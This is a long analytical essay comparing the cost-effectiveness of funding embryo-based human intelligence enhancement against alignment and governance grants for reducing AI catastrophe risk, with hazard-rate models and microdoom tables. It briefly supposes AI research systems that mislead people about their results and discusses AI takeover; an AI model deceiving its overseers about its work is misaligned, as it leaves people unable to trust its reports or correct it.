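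Newer models whose training data probably included the published method still failed to match its results, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. They also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Their write-ups made the results look more original than they were, and human researchers had to check everything.

This supports Benson-Tilsen's view that AI is better at speeding up research than at replacing the people who have the ideas. But the test covers only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. To support enhancement, the result would still have to hold in the 2050s, when the first strongly enhanced children could start work. If AI kept improving at its current rate, even a very large gain in human ability might delay the replacement of human researchers only briefly.

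Enhanced people could still be useful for judging AI research. If AI systems do most of the research but sometimes mislead people about it, someone has to decide which results to trust, and that may be the hardest work left. This would only help if humans can reject an AI system's answer, which again requires slow AI progress or a deliberate limit on AI.

### Adults as a way round the delay

A method that worked on adults would remove the 20 years of growing up from the formula, multiplying the benefit by 2.8 at a 5% hazard, by 8 at 10% and by 87 at 20%. Starting in 10 years instead of 15 would then add 2.1 points at a 10% hazard and 0.18 points at 20%.

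The sooner someone expects AI to arrive, the lower the chance of success they should accept from an adult method. At a 5% hazard, an adult project is the better choice if it is more than about a third as likely to succeed as an equally fast reprogenetics project. At 20%, it would need to be only one eightieth as likely to succeed, though both projects would be worth very little.

An adult method that arrives 20 years after reprogenetics has no advantage left, and Benson-Tilsen expects adult methods to take decades without an enormous investment. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from large numbers of people already alive, while someone testing a treatment on adult brains might wait a year for each result. Volunteers would also get better at the tests with practice, making it harder to tell whether the treatment worked. Animals are a poor substitute because nobody has a good measure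 of animal intelligence that carries over to humans. Reprogenetics also needs new laboratory techniques, but scientists can test most of those in animals or cells.

He also cares about scale. Wisdom, creativity and persistence are probably harder to enhance than intelligence, so many people would need to be enhanced for some to combine these traits with very high ability by chance. Parents who already use IVF could adopt reprogenetics fairly easily. Even so, he says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join a project to enhance adults if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

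AI might shorten the laboratory work for both reprogenetics and adult methods. TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, asks how much AI would speed up biology if regulation or stalled progress kept it from gaining new kinds of ability. He suggests that some tasks might go ten or a hundred times faster, while designing new experiments and understanding concepts might speed up only a little. If AI brought reprogenetics forward from ten years away to five, the children would still need two decades to grow up. Adult methods could gain more if the slow part is analysis rather than waiting to see how a volunteer's brain responds.

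### A year of acceleration and a year of pause

In 2023, Benson-Tilsen wrote that if enhanced people could solve alignment and others couldn't, having them a year sooner would be "almost as valuable" as delaying AGI by a year. His 2026 version drops the "almost" and says that if humanity has only one long-term solution, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as extending a pause by a year.

In the model, delaying every possible date of catastrophe by a year has exactly the same effect on the plan's chance of success as starting the plan a year earlier. The plan succeeds if it finishes before catastrophe, so only the gap between the two dates matters, and both changes alter that gap by the same amount. This holds regardless of the hazard or how long the research takes.

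A year's pause and a year's acceleration of enhancement are equally valuable only if enhancement is the only way to avoid catastrophe, which assumes, as Benson-Tilsen does, that current alignment research is almost hopeless. Otherwise the pause is worth more, because it also gives ordinary alignment researchers, diplomats and regulators more time. Suppose unenhanced researchers have a 1% chance each year of solving alignment, and the annual hazard is 5%. Their extra year of work alone is then worth about 0.8 points, twice the 0.4 points gained by accelerating enhancement by a year.

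A pause also makes enhancement much more valuable. If the hazard is 20% a year but a 30-year pause begins now, starting enhancement in 10 years instead of 15 is worth 1.7 percentage points, or about 17,000 microdooms, compared with 21 microdooms without the pause. Even a 5% chance of such a pause would raise the expected benefit to about 860 microdooms. For somebody who expects AI to become dangerous very soon, the value of enhancement therefore depends mainly on how likely a pause of several decades is.

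Benson-Tilsen compares a pause without a long-term solution to bailing water out of a boat without patching the hull. This is a good argument for starting slow projects before a pause begins. It favours enhancement in particular only if a few decades of ordinary research, perhaps with help from AI systems that people can control, wouldn't produce a long-term solution.

### Which timelines offer more leverage

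The calculations so far weight each timeline by its probability. A donor should also consider leverage, meaning how much good the money could do if a given timeline turned out to be correct. Donors sometimes focus on short timelines because the risk seems higher and fewer people are prepared. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this reasoning by comparing worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

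Longer timelines give the people working on the problem more time to learn, raise money and train researchers. They also give governments and other funders time to get involved, which makes each additional donor less important. Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away. People who can start useful work now should focus on the early part of that range, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a year or two.

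The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. Forethought's two estimators thought that preventing a takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They also thought it would be worth 55% to 90% more in the 2035 world than in the 2045 world, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. They have little confidence in these numbers and say the ranking could have been reversed if they had made the estimates on a different day. Microdooms don't measure these differences, but even if the estimates were correct, they would reduce the benefit of enhancement in late worlds by less than half.

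Even the latest date in Forethought's argument against focusing on 2027 is too early for enhancement, since a child born in 2031 would be only 14 in 2045. The argument supports shifting a funder's focus later by about eight years, but enhancement would require a shift of 40 years.

If the world lasted long enough for enhanced people to start work, they would also join a much larger field. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If AI safety grew by only 10% a year, it would go from 3,000 people to about 20,000 in 20 years. With logarithmic returns, an additional researcher would then be worth about a seventh as much as today. A few more good researchers would add little, though exceptional ability might still be scarce.

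Benson-Tilsen and Forethought draw nearly opposite conclusions about short timelines. Benson-Tilsen thinks that if AGI is five years away, almost nothing will help unless alignment is easy, so funders should focus on scenarios where there is time for a real solution. Forethought thinks experienced people can do a great deal even if timelines are short. The disagreement is again about how much ordinary alignment work can achieve.

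A donor could also wait a few years to see whether the slow case is becoming more likely. In the mixed example, waiting five years would raise the probability of the slow case from 20% to 56%, and if AI turned out to be moving quickly, the donor could spend the money on something faster. Forethought warns, however, that postponing work aimed at long timelines can sometimes do harm. For enhancement, the loss depends largely on the laboratory work. If each experiment has to wait for the last one, a donor who starts in 2031 may be unable to make up the five lost years, however much they spend.

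## Estimating the chance that enhancement raises the risk

Enhanced people who grow up in time could still make an AI catastrophe more likely, because some of them would build AI. The model in *The benefit of intervening sooner* can't represent this possibility. It assumes that catastrophe is certain without the plan, so there is no chance of survival for the plan to reduce. It also assumes that the plan doesn't affect when catastrophe arrives. The gain is then the probability that catastrophe falls between two finishing dates, which can't be negative. Scaling the gain down for the chance that AI would have been safe anyway can't make it negative either.

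### Two competing rates

A model that can return a negative value has to start with some chance of survival. Suppose ruin arrives at a rate λ per year and safety at a rate μ. Safety here means anything that ends the danger for good, such as a working method of alignment or a ban that governments can enforce indefinitely. The chance that neither has happened by year t is e^(−(λ+μ)t), so the chance that safety comes first is:

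survival = ∫ μ × e^(−(λ+μ)t) dt = μ / (λ + μ), from t = 0 to infinity

Now suppose enhancement speeds up ruin by a fraction a and safety by a fraction b. (In the time model, the same letters stood for starting times.) Then:

survival = μ(1 + b) / [λ(1 + a) + μ(1 + b)]

If enhancement raises the rate of ruin, λ, by a fraction a and the rate of safety, μ, by a fraction b, it multiplies the odds of survival, μ/λ, by (1 + b)/(1 + a). The chance of survival therefore rises only if b is greater than a. For example, a 3% rate of ruin and a 1% rate of safety give a 25% chance of survival without enhancement.

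| Ruin speeds up by | Safety speeds up by | Survival | Change | Change if the speed-up starts in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 26.7% | +1.7 points | +0.5 points |
| 20% | 20% | 25.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 23.4% | −1.6 points | −0.5 points |

The last column is smaller because there is only a 30% chance that the outcome is still open after 30 years. Waiting for the children to grow up reduces the harm and the benefit by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the sign of the net effect.

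McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a different model that leads to the same rule. He guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. If AI would otherwise arrive 20 years after the enhanced people start work, alignment research in that time would lower the risk by 20 points. If they speed up AI by 10% and alignment by 20%, the reduction becomes 20 × 1.2/1.1, or 21.8 points. If they speed up AI by 20% and alignment by 10%, it becomes 18.3 points.

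Some effects could begin before the children grow up. AI developers might hurry because they fear that enhanced people will replace or stop them, and governments might pursue AGI more urgently if a rival is enhancing its population and not sharing the method. In the favourable case above, a rise of just under 4% in the rate of ruin during the 30-year wait would cancel the benefit. A credible plan for enhancement could also help during the wait by making AGI seem less necessary, though Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* calls this effect "presumably not very large".

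### Where the extra people would work

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen gives his reasons for thinking that human intelligence amplification (HIA) lowers existential risk from AGI. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he collects every reason he could find for thinking that it raises the risk. He doesn't believe many of these reasons as stated, but some give him "real pause". He doesn't assume that only well-meaning people would get the technology, because he thinks restricting it would be impractical and wrong.

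One of his main worries is that very able people may be drawn to building AI. He distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in large training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Money and status attract people to Red research, which has grown quickly despite warnings about AGI. Enhancement would probably speed up Blue research more, because a lack of difficult ideas holds it back. Blue research is also harder to regulate, since it doesn't need a large data centre that inspectors could find.

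However, enhancement might do no harm even if most enhanced AI researchers worked on capabilities (making AI more powerful). If they divide between capabilities and safety in the same proportion as today's researchers, both fields grow by the same percentage, and a is roughly equal to b. Suppose 60,000 people work on capabilities, 20 for each of the 3,000 in AI safety. At 1% uptake, a year of chromosome selection would produce 1,700 extra people with IQs above 145. If 1% of them entered AI safety, the field would gain 17 people, or 0.57%. Capabilities would grow by the same percentage if 340 of them, a fifth, joined. But 1% is about three times the present share entering AI safety, so assuming it makes enhancement look beneficial unless the share entering capabilities triples too.

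A commenter on the second essay pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk, even now that everyone has heard of AI. They concluded that intelligence does little for strategic judgement, so enhancement might create new problems without helping people deal with the biggest one. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and was still thinking it through. But almost nobody of average ability works on AI risk either, so the small number of high-IQ people who do isn't evidence that ability makes no difference.

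Safety also depends on work that more capable researchers can't speed up much. Benson-Tilsen expects that persuading the public, negotiating rules and changing developers' minds will take time and effort, mostly from people who are already alive. If half of μ comes from such work, a 20% speed-up in alignment research raises μ by only 10%, and an equal speed-up in all research could do harm. Capabilities research is also limited by things like chips and money, so *a* would also be smaller than the speed-up in research.

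### Whether alignment needs rare insight

The best reason to expect b to exceed a is that alignment may need exceptional ability more than capabilities research does. McAleese argues that people could build superintelligent AI by trial and error, whereas alignment might require foresight, planning and mathematical ability. Benson-Tilsen adds that someone who fails to build AGI can try again, while someone who builds it and fails to align it may kill everyone. If people get only one attempt at alignment, they have to solve more of the problem by thinking.

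His second essay gives reasons why alignment might still gain less. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments in parallel, and a new training method often works with many existing systems. An alignment insight may only rule out one approach, and alignment researchers need to understand most of the known constraints before making progress. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and judgement, which IQ predicts less well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the related concern that AI systems that do research may speed up safety less than capabilities because safety is harder to measure.

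Whether enhancement raises the risk may depend on how much ability it adds. Benson-Tilsen says that alignment benefits most from a larger number of extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research also benefits from a larger number who are somewhat above average. If so, embryo selection, which adds four or five IQ points, could raise the risk even if a method that added 60 points would lower it.

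Some people doubt that solving alignment depends on a rare insight. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* measures the problem in person-years, guesses that it is probably easier than the Apollo programme, and puts progress so far at 10% to 20%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his probability of AI-caused human extinction from 40% to 50% down to 5% to 8%. If the risk is that low, it also matters less whether enhancement raises or lowers it. For small values of a and b, the change in survival is about S × (1 − S) × (b − a), where S is the chance of survival without enhancement. S × (1 − S) is 0.19 when S is 25%, but only 0.06 when S is 93.5%.

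### Better decisions and less reason to gamble

Benson-Tilsen's general argument for enhancement is a reversal test. He asks whether making people less intelligent would lower the risk, answers no, and thinks it unlikely that the present level of intelligence is the best one. His answer is open to doubt because less intelligent people would also build AI more slowly. Someone who expects enhancement to speed up dangerous AI more than safety work should also expect lower intelligence to reduce the risk.

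Benson-Tilsen's more specific arguments are about motives. People often justify AGI by the cures, scientific discoveries and wealth it might bring. If millions of very able people were already providing these, there would be less reason to risk building AGI. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI developers and negotiating treaties. He suspects that bad childhood experiences push some clever people towards AGI research, and that having more peers of similar ability would help. He doesn't know whether this describes 4% of them or 40%.

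He also expects more capable developers to understand the danger better, and to find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who clearly know more than they do. But ability can also help people find reasons for what they already want to do, and the record so far isn't encouraging. According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), Shane Legg gave talks about the risk of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind.

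If enhancement became widely available, it could help the majority who don't want AGI built restrain the minority who do. But it could also start political conflicts that distract from AI or make countries less willing to cooperate. Governments that defy international pressure against enhancement might defy AI rules too. Enhancement could also cause harm without AI. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* describes an older argument by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so help malicious people make weapons of mass destruction.

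### Whether enhanced people would be dangerous themselves

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues on his blog that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. Developers can monitor an AI system's reasoning, control its training data, restore an earlier version and copy a system they trust, but they can't do any of this with a person. Choosing a genome gives only indirect control over character, and each experiment would take about 20 years. Every enhanced person would be different, so good results with one would not guarantee good results with the next. If a tenth of them turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, society might already depend on their decisions and would have no acceptable way to correct the mistake.

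*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It argues that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so the problem should be manageable if they are visibly altruistic to begin with, gain intelligence slowly and work in well-designed institutions. The page concedes that a power grab is a reasonable worry.

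Much of this disagreement is about scale. Millidge imagines spending about $1 trillion a year to create 10 million people, potentially with IQs of 300 or more. Chromosome selection would add 1,700 people a year to the roughly 230,000 working-age Americans who already score above 145. Because people differ, they can also notice and oppose one another's mistakes more easily than identical copies of an AI system could, which offers some protection. Benson-Tilsen worries that power could become concentrated if the first large cohort forms a close community, shares the same blind spots and persuades others to let it pursue AGI.

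Any danger from enhanced people themselves counts towards *a*. If the risk of ruin would otherwise be 3% a year, an extra 0.1 percentage points a year from enhanced people would add about three percentage points to *a*.

### What a pause changes

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the AI race has to stop first. Even very able people might need years or decades to solve alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to win a race against AI companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race also makes safety work less productive, because doubling the speed of AI progress halves the time researchers have to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one arrives.

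No such halt is in force. MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) describes a bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. The bill would stop the construction and expansion of AI data centres until AI met several conditions, including being safe. Such a law would lower λ by restricting Red research, but it would leave Blue research mostly alone. Much of the remaining danger would then come from the kind of research that enhancement speeds up most, so a pause could make the world safer and still increase *a*.

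A pause would make enhancement's effect on survival larger, whether that effect is good or bad. If a pause lowers the rate of ruin from 3% to 1%, the chance of survival without enhancement is 50%, and there is a 55% chance that the outcome is still undecided after 30 years. If enhancement then speeds up ruin by 5% and safety by 20%, it raises the chance of survival by 1.8 percentage points, more than three times the gain in the favourable case without a pause. If enhanced people mostly join Blue research, and the speed-ups are 20% for ruin and 10% for safety, the chance of survival falls by 1.2 percentage points.

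Enhanced children would also need the pause to last. A moratorium would protect them for longer than a pause that ends automatically, because it stays in place until society decides to lift it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord prefers a moratorium to such a pause.

### The same test for alignment grants

McAleese lists AI safety research, but not cognitive enhancement, among the actions that are very likely to help and unlikely to backfire. Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives reasons to doubt that alignment research belongs on that list. At OpenAI, researchers who wanted to make AI safe helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. People preferred the answers of one model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger without this training. OpenAI used the technique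 in ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Alignment researchers also helped start DeepMind's first large language model and build the predecessor to Anthropic's Claude.

Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF, though Ngo finds this unconvincing. In the replies to an earlier post in the *What just happened?* series, one reader asked what the ratio of alignment to capabilities progress would have been if nobody had publicly worked on alignment. Another suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance. Both points bear on a and b, which measure changes from what would have happened anyway.

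A typical alignment grant passes the test easily because it pays for safety work directly. Adding one average researcher to a field of 3,000 would increase it by one part in 3,000. If 60,000 people work on capabilities, that researcher would have to advance capabilities as much as 20 typical capabilities researchers do for a to equal b. Most alignment projects probably fall far short of this, but RLHF may have exceeded it. A few projects could therefore determine whether the field as a whole raises or lowers the risk.

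Funders can try to avoid such projects. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes funding only work whose measured spillover into capabilities is below a critical level. That level is higher when dangerous AI is further in the future and lower when more safety work remains.

Even a grant to an AI company can pass this test. In the discussion of *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Ryan Greenblatt imagined a grant that made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. He thought this would be an excellent trade, but he also thought the real speed-up was probably far greater. If only a hundredth of the extra focus became faster progress for the whole field, b would be 0.05%, and the grant would do good unless it sped up the race by more than that.

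Successful alignment could also do harm by making AI more useful to whoever controls it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats alignment's effect on catastrophic misuse as an open empirical question, and *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could be used for censorship. Neither paper recommends giving up on alignment.

### Governance grants

A governance grant can help by slowing dangerous AI development, which lowers the rate of ruin. Cutting that rate by 1% helps about as much as raising the rate of safety by 1%. But the grant does harm if it provokes stronger opposition, encourages a race or leads to a badly designed pause.

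Bostrom (2026) argues in a working paper that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. He judges the timing of superintelligence by its effects on individual people, including the benefits they would lose by waiting, so his conclusions about the best date can't be converted directly into microdooms. McAleese describes how a pause could raise the risk itself. If chips kept getting cheaper while AI development was paused, more groups could afford to build dangerous AI when it resumed. Ngo thinks AI researchers have often used this argument to excuse work they wanted to do anyway. His suspicion is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false.

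Raising awareness could backfire too. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* quotes Ngo's view that trying to make the US government take AGI much more seriously is likely to repeat earlier mistakes. A government convinced of AGI's importance might regulate it or try to build it first.

### Net signs for the three kinds of grant

The earlier estimates used a 10% chance of harm for alignment and governance grants, or a net sign of 0.8. Given the history of RLHF, 20% is also defensible for alignment. The ranges below are judgements, and all assume that harm and benefit are equal in size.

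| Grant | Chance of harm | Net sign |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10–20% | 0.8 to 0.6 |
| Governance | 10–25% | 0.8 to 0.5 |
| Enhancement, gains of 20 points or more | 20–40% | 0.6 to 0.2 |
| Enhancement, gains of a few points | 40–50% | 0.2 to 0 |

For large ability gains, a 30% chance of harm is a reasonable working figure. The argument from rare insight favours enhancement, but nothing directs the children towards safety work, and AI companies would have strong reasons to recruit them. Subtracting the 30% chance of harm from the 70% chance of benefit gives a net sign of 0.4, half the working figure for alignment. This twofold difference would not overturn a tenfold advantage in cost-effectiveness.

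The exact probability matters much more near 50%. Raising the chance of harm from 45% to 49% lowers the net sign from 0.1 to 0.02, which removes four-fifths of the expected benefit. A donor who thinks enhancement is equally likely to speed up ruin or safety, and by the same amount, has no reason to fund it to reduce AI risk, however cheap it is.

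## A full worked comparison and how far to trust it

A donor needs to know the size of enhancement's net effect, as well as its sign, to compare it with alignment grants. Suppose a donor spends $100 million and makes strong reprogenetics available in nine years instead of ten. If the annual hazard of dangerous AI is 5%, the programme averts about 8.5 microdooms per million dollars, compared with 1.9 for funding another alignment career. At a 10% hazard it averts 1.4, and at 20% only 0.015. These figures for the programme don't subtract any harm it might do. The two options are equally cost-effective at a hazard of just over 9% a year, so a donor's choice depends mainly on when they expect dangerous AI.

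### The base case

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a strong method without the grant | 10 years | Assumed, within Benson-Tilsen's 5 to 20 |
| Acceleration | 1 year | Assumed |
| Cost of that year | $100M | Assumed |
| Growing up, then research | 20 years, then ten stages averaging 2 years | Sourced, from Benson-Tilsen's time model |
| Annual hazard | 5% | Sourced, from the same model |
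| Chance that the plan is needed and works | 20% | Assumed |
| Value of one alignment career | 5.8 microdooms | Calculated from a sourced model, for 3,000 people |
| Cost of that career | $3M | Assumed, between $1.5M in salary and $6M at 2026 funding levels |
| Governance grant | 2 microdooms per $1M | Judgement, from several sourced guesses |

A sourced input is one that somebody has published, which doesn't mean that anyone has measured it. The 20% could stand for a 40% chance that AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe and a 50% chance that enhanced researchers would prevent it. At a 5% hazard, the gain from one year of acceleration is:

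(0.95^9 − 0.95^10) × 0.358 × 0.377 = 0.00425, or 4,250 microdooms

The last two factors are the chances of avoiding a catastrophe during the 20 years of childhood and during the ten research stages. Multiplying by 20% and dividing by $100 million gives 8.5 microdooms per million dollars. The alignment career gives 5.8 / 3, or 1.9.

The next table also applies the net sign of 0.4 for large ability gains. With a net sign of 0.8, the alignment figure falls from 1.9 to 1.5. The governance figure of 2 already allows for harm.

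| Annual hazard | Enhancement, before harm | Enhancement, after harm | Best of the three, after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 6.0 | Enhancement |
| 5% | 8.5 | 3.4 | Enhancement |
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.56 | Governance |
| 20% | 0.015 | 0.006 | Governance |
| 30% | 0.00009 | 0.00004 | Governance |

After allowing for harm, enhancement is as cost-effective as alignment at a hazard of 7.4% and as governance at 6.6%. These thresholds are close together because enhancement loses value quickly as the hazard rises. If the other inputs combined were ten times more favourable to enhancement, the break-even hazard against alignment, before allowing for harm, would rise only from 9% to about 15%. Enhancement's value peaks at a hazard of about 2%, where it is nearly eight times as cost-effective as alignment, so if the other inputs combined were ten times less favourable, it would be less cost-effective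 than alignment at every hazard.

Benson-Tilsen's own risk estimate is near the peak. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he puts the odds of AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20%, equivalent to a hazard of about 1% a year. At that rate, the programme would avert about 12 microdooms per million dollars, before subtracting any harm it does. If his 20% already allows for the possibility that AGI is safe, multiplying by the chance that the plan is needed counts that possibility twice. Removing that factor raises the result to about 30.

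### Which inputs decide the ranking

Before counting harm, enhancement is 4.4 times as cost-effective as alignment in the base case. The next table shows how this ratio changes when one input is varied at a time. The break-even value is the value of that input at which the two grants are equally cost-effective.

| Input | Range | Ratio at each end | Moves the ratio by a factor of | Break-even value |
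|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual hazard | 2% to 20% | 7.7 to 0.008 | 970 | 9.2% |
| Value of one alignment career | 0.3 to 16 microdooms | 85 to 1.6 | 53 | 26 microdooms |
| Cost per year of acceleration | $50M to $2B | 8.8 to 0.22 | 40 | $440M |
| Cost of one alignment career | $170,000 to $6M | 0.25 to 8.8 | 35 | $680,000 |
| Chance that the plan is needed and works | 2% to 40% | 0.44 to 8.8 | 20 | 4.5% |
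| Length of the enhanced people's research | 10 to 40 years | 7.2 to 1.7 | 4 | 50 years |
| Net sign of enhancement, with alignment at 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.1 to 3.3 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Wait for the method without the grant | 5 to 20 years | 5.7 to 2.6 | 2 | 39 years |

The hazard matters most by far, but the alignment side is hardly more certain than the enhancement side. Its two inputs, the value of a career and its cost, could together change the ratio by a factor of about 1,900. The lowest value for a career assumes that alignment research could remove only one percentage point of risk, and the highest assumes 20 points and McAleese's headcount of 1,109. The lowest cost is that of training a MATS fellow, assuming the programme deserves 30% of the credit, and it excludes the fellow's salary.

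Other estimates suggest that 1.9 is a reasonable middle value. Sempere gets a median of 3.7 for the field's average dollar, which should be better than the marginal dollar. A commenter on Impact List, a ranking of philanthropists, quotes the list's price for AI safety as $1.2 million per microdoom, or about 0.8 microdooms per million dollars.

When the method would arrive anyway matters little. At a 5% hazard, each extra year of waiting reduces the value of the programme by only 5%. A donor can therefore decide without knowing whether strong reprogenetics is 8 or 15 years away, as long as they know how much sooner a grant would make it arrive.

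### Mixed timelines and a pause

Few donors believe in a single constant hazard. In an informal 2026 survey of 125 of Alexander's readers, summarised by Putera, respondents estimated when AI could do 90% of mid-2026 knowledge-work jobs. Those who worked on forecasting, policy or safety gave the earliest median date, 2028. Such AI isn't necessarily dangerous, but someone who expects it that soon might hold the mixed beliefs in the earlier example, putting 80% weight on a 30% hazard and 20% on a slow case with a 3% hazard.

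For this donor, the programme averts 2.7 microdooms per million dollars before counting harm, compared with 1.9 for alignment. After counting harm, the programme averts 1.1 and alignment 1.5. To prefer enhancement, the donor would have to give the slow case more than 14% weight before counting harm, or more than 28% after.

This comparison is unfair to enhancement because it discounts the enhanced researchers' work for the risk of an early catastrophe, but not the alignment researcher's. A simple correction is to assume that a catastrophe would end the alignment researcher's ten-year career early, and that results take three years to influence how companies build AI. At a 5% annual hazard, the researcher completes 78% of the career on average, and there is an 86% chance that the world lasts another three years. Together these reduce the estimated value of the researcher's work by a third.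 At a 20% hazard, the reduction is about four-fifths.

| Belief, all figures after harm | Enhancement | Alignment, uncorrected | Alignment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% hazard | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% hazard | 0.56 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| 20% hazard | 0.006 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 80% weight on a 30% hazard, 20% on 3% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 20% hazard, with a 5% chance of a 30-year pause first | 0.26 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
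| 20% hazard after a certain 30-year pause | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The correction raises the break-even hazard from 7.4% to 9.3% and reverses the ranking for the donor with mixed beliefs. But it probably goes too far. If returns are logarithmic in total research, a year of work adds more when less research has come before it, as would be the case if AI arrives soon. A donor who pays a salary year by year can also stop paying if AI takes over the research. The best figure for alignment is somewhere between the two columns, and that range includes the point where the ranking changes for a donor with mixed beliefs.

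A pause changes the ranking more reliably. At a 20% hazard, a donor should prefer enhancement if the chance of a 30-year pause is above about 31% using the uncorrected alignment figure, or about 8% using the corrected one. However, thirty years of ordinary research might also solve alignment without enhanced people. If that possibility halved the chance that enhancement is needed, the estimate for enhancement with a guaranteed pause would fall from 5.0 to 2.5 microdooms per million dollars, close to the governance figure.

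Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view of what to do after a shutdown. On their website, *If Anyone Builds It*, they call enhancement the most promising of several non-AI options and say it needs much more investment, though its success is very uncertain. They recommend investing in other options too.

### What a year of acceleration costs

The $100 million figure has less evidence behind it than any other input that could plausibly change the ranking. In its own funding appeal, the Berkeley Genomics Project writes "This is hard to say" about whether the work is tractable.

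The closest thing to a published price is for one component, lab-made eggs. Ovelle Bio has estimated that its own primate research facility would cost $50 million and speed up its work by about a year. That is half the base-case price, but speeding up one company doesn't necessarily speed up the field. If a competitor succeeds first, Ovelle's faster progress won't make the eggs available any sooner. And if reprogenetics also needs a safe way to sort chromosomes, and that takes longer to develop, having eggs a year earlier won't mean the first enhanced children are born any sooner.

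One competitor, Conception, reports in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it turned blood cells into stem cells, and then into miniature ovaries containing early egg cells that are not yet mature. Its collaborator Katsuhiko Hayashi had made usable eggs from mouse skin cells in 2016, so the field took ten years to go from working mouse eggs to immature human ones. Sperm also still seem difficult to make. Delange's *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (2026) describes the scientific and safety problems that researchers still see in making human sperm in the laboratory. This evidence is compatible with a wait of about ten years for a strong method, but it is of little use for estimating how much sooner money could produce one.

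A past grant could provide better evidence. OHSU (2022), a university in Oregon, announced that Open Philanthropy had given it $4 million over three years for research on lab-made eggs. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, who led the research, expected the method to take about a decade to be ready. The US National Institutes of Health doesn't fund this kind of work, so the research might have gone much more slowly without the grant. To match the base-case price, the $4 million would have had to make the method ready only 15 days sooner. That seems achievable, but when strong reprogenetics arrives may not depend on when this one method is ready.

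Private investment, by contrast, raises the estimated cost of advancing the field by a year. According to The Washington Post's *A company is trying to unlock the key to ageing*, technology investors including Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel have put hundreds of millions of dollars into reproductive technology. If the relevant part of the field already spent $300 million a year, a year of progress would cost $300 million on average, and an extra year gained by doubling the budget would probably cost more. But much of the money goes to products unrelated to enhancement. Gameto, for example, which says it has raised $127 million, is trying to meet an immediate need in fertility treatment.

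Spending also doesn't guarantee progress. Undark (2026) reports that Manhattan Genomics, a start-up that wanted to edit embryos, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. One of them has since started another company with a similar aim.

*Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics* concedes that it is generally hard for an outsider to speed up a field whose main parts already have substantial funding. It argues that gaps remain because governments restrict grants, investors worry about regulation and philanthropists worry about their reputations. One possible gap is a primate research centre, which would become crucial if the one at OHSU closed. The $100 million figure could easily be too high if a donor finds a gap that is holding everything else up, but it could be far too low if the donor merely adds money to work that is already going well.

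The donor can also work backwards from the hazard and ask what price would be acceptable:

| Annual hazard | Highest price per year that matches alignment, before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $775M | $390M |
| 5% | $440M | $220M |
| 10% | $72M | $36M |
| 20% | $800,000 | $400,000 |

At a constant 20% hazard, we can conclude that enhancement is a poor buy without a precise estimate of its price. At 5%, the acceptable price is in the middle of the plausible range, so better evidence could change the decision.

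A more useful estimate would start with a list of the steps between today's science and a healthy child. Scientists who don't stand to receive the grant could estimate how long each step would take with and without the money. The donor would then count only the time saved on the slowest sequence of steps. Funders could also compare the original timetables of past grants, such as OHSU's, with what happened.

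### Why a large estimate should shrink

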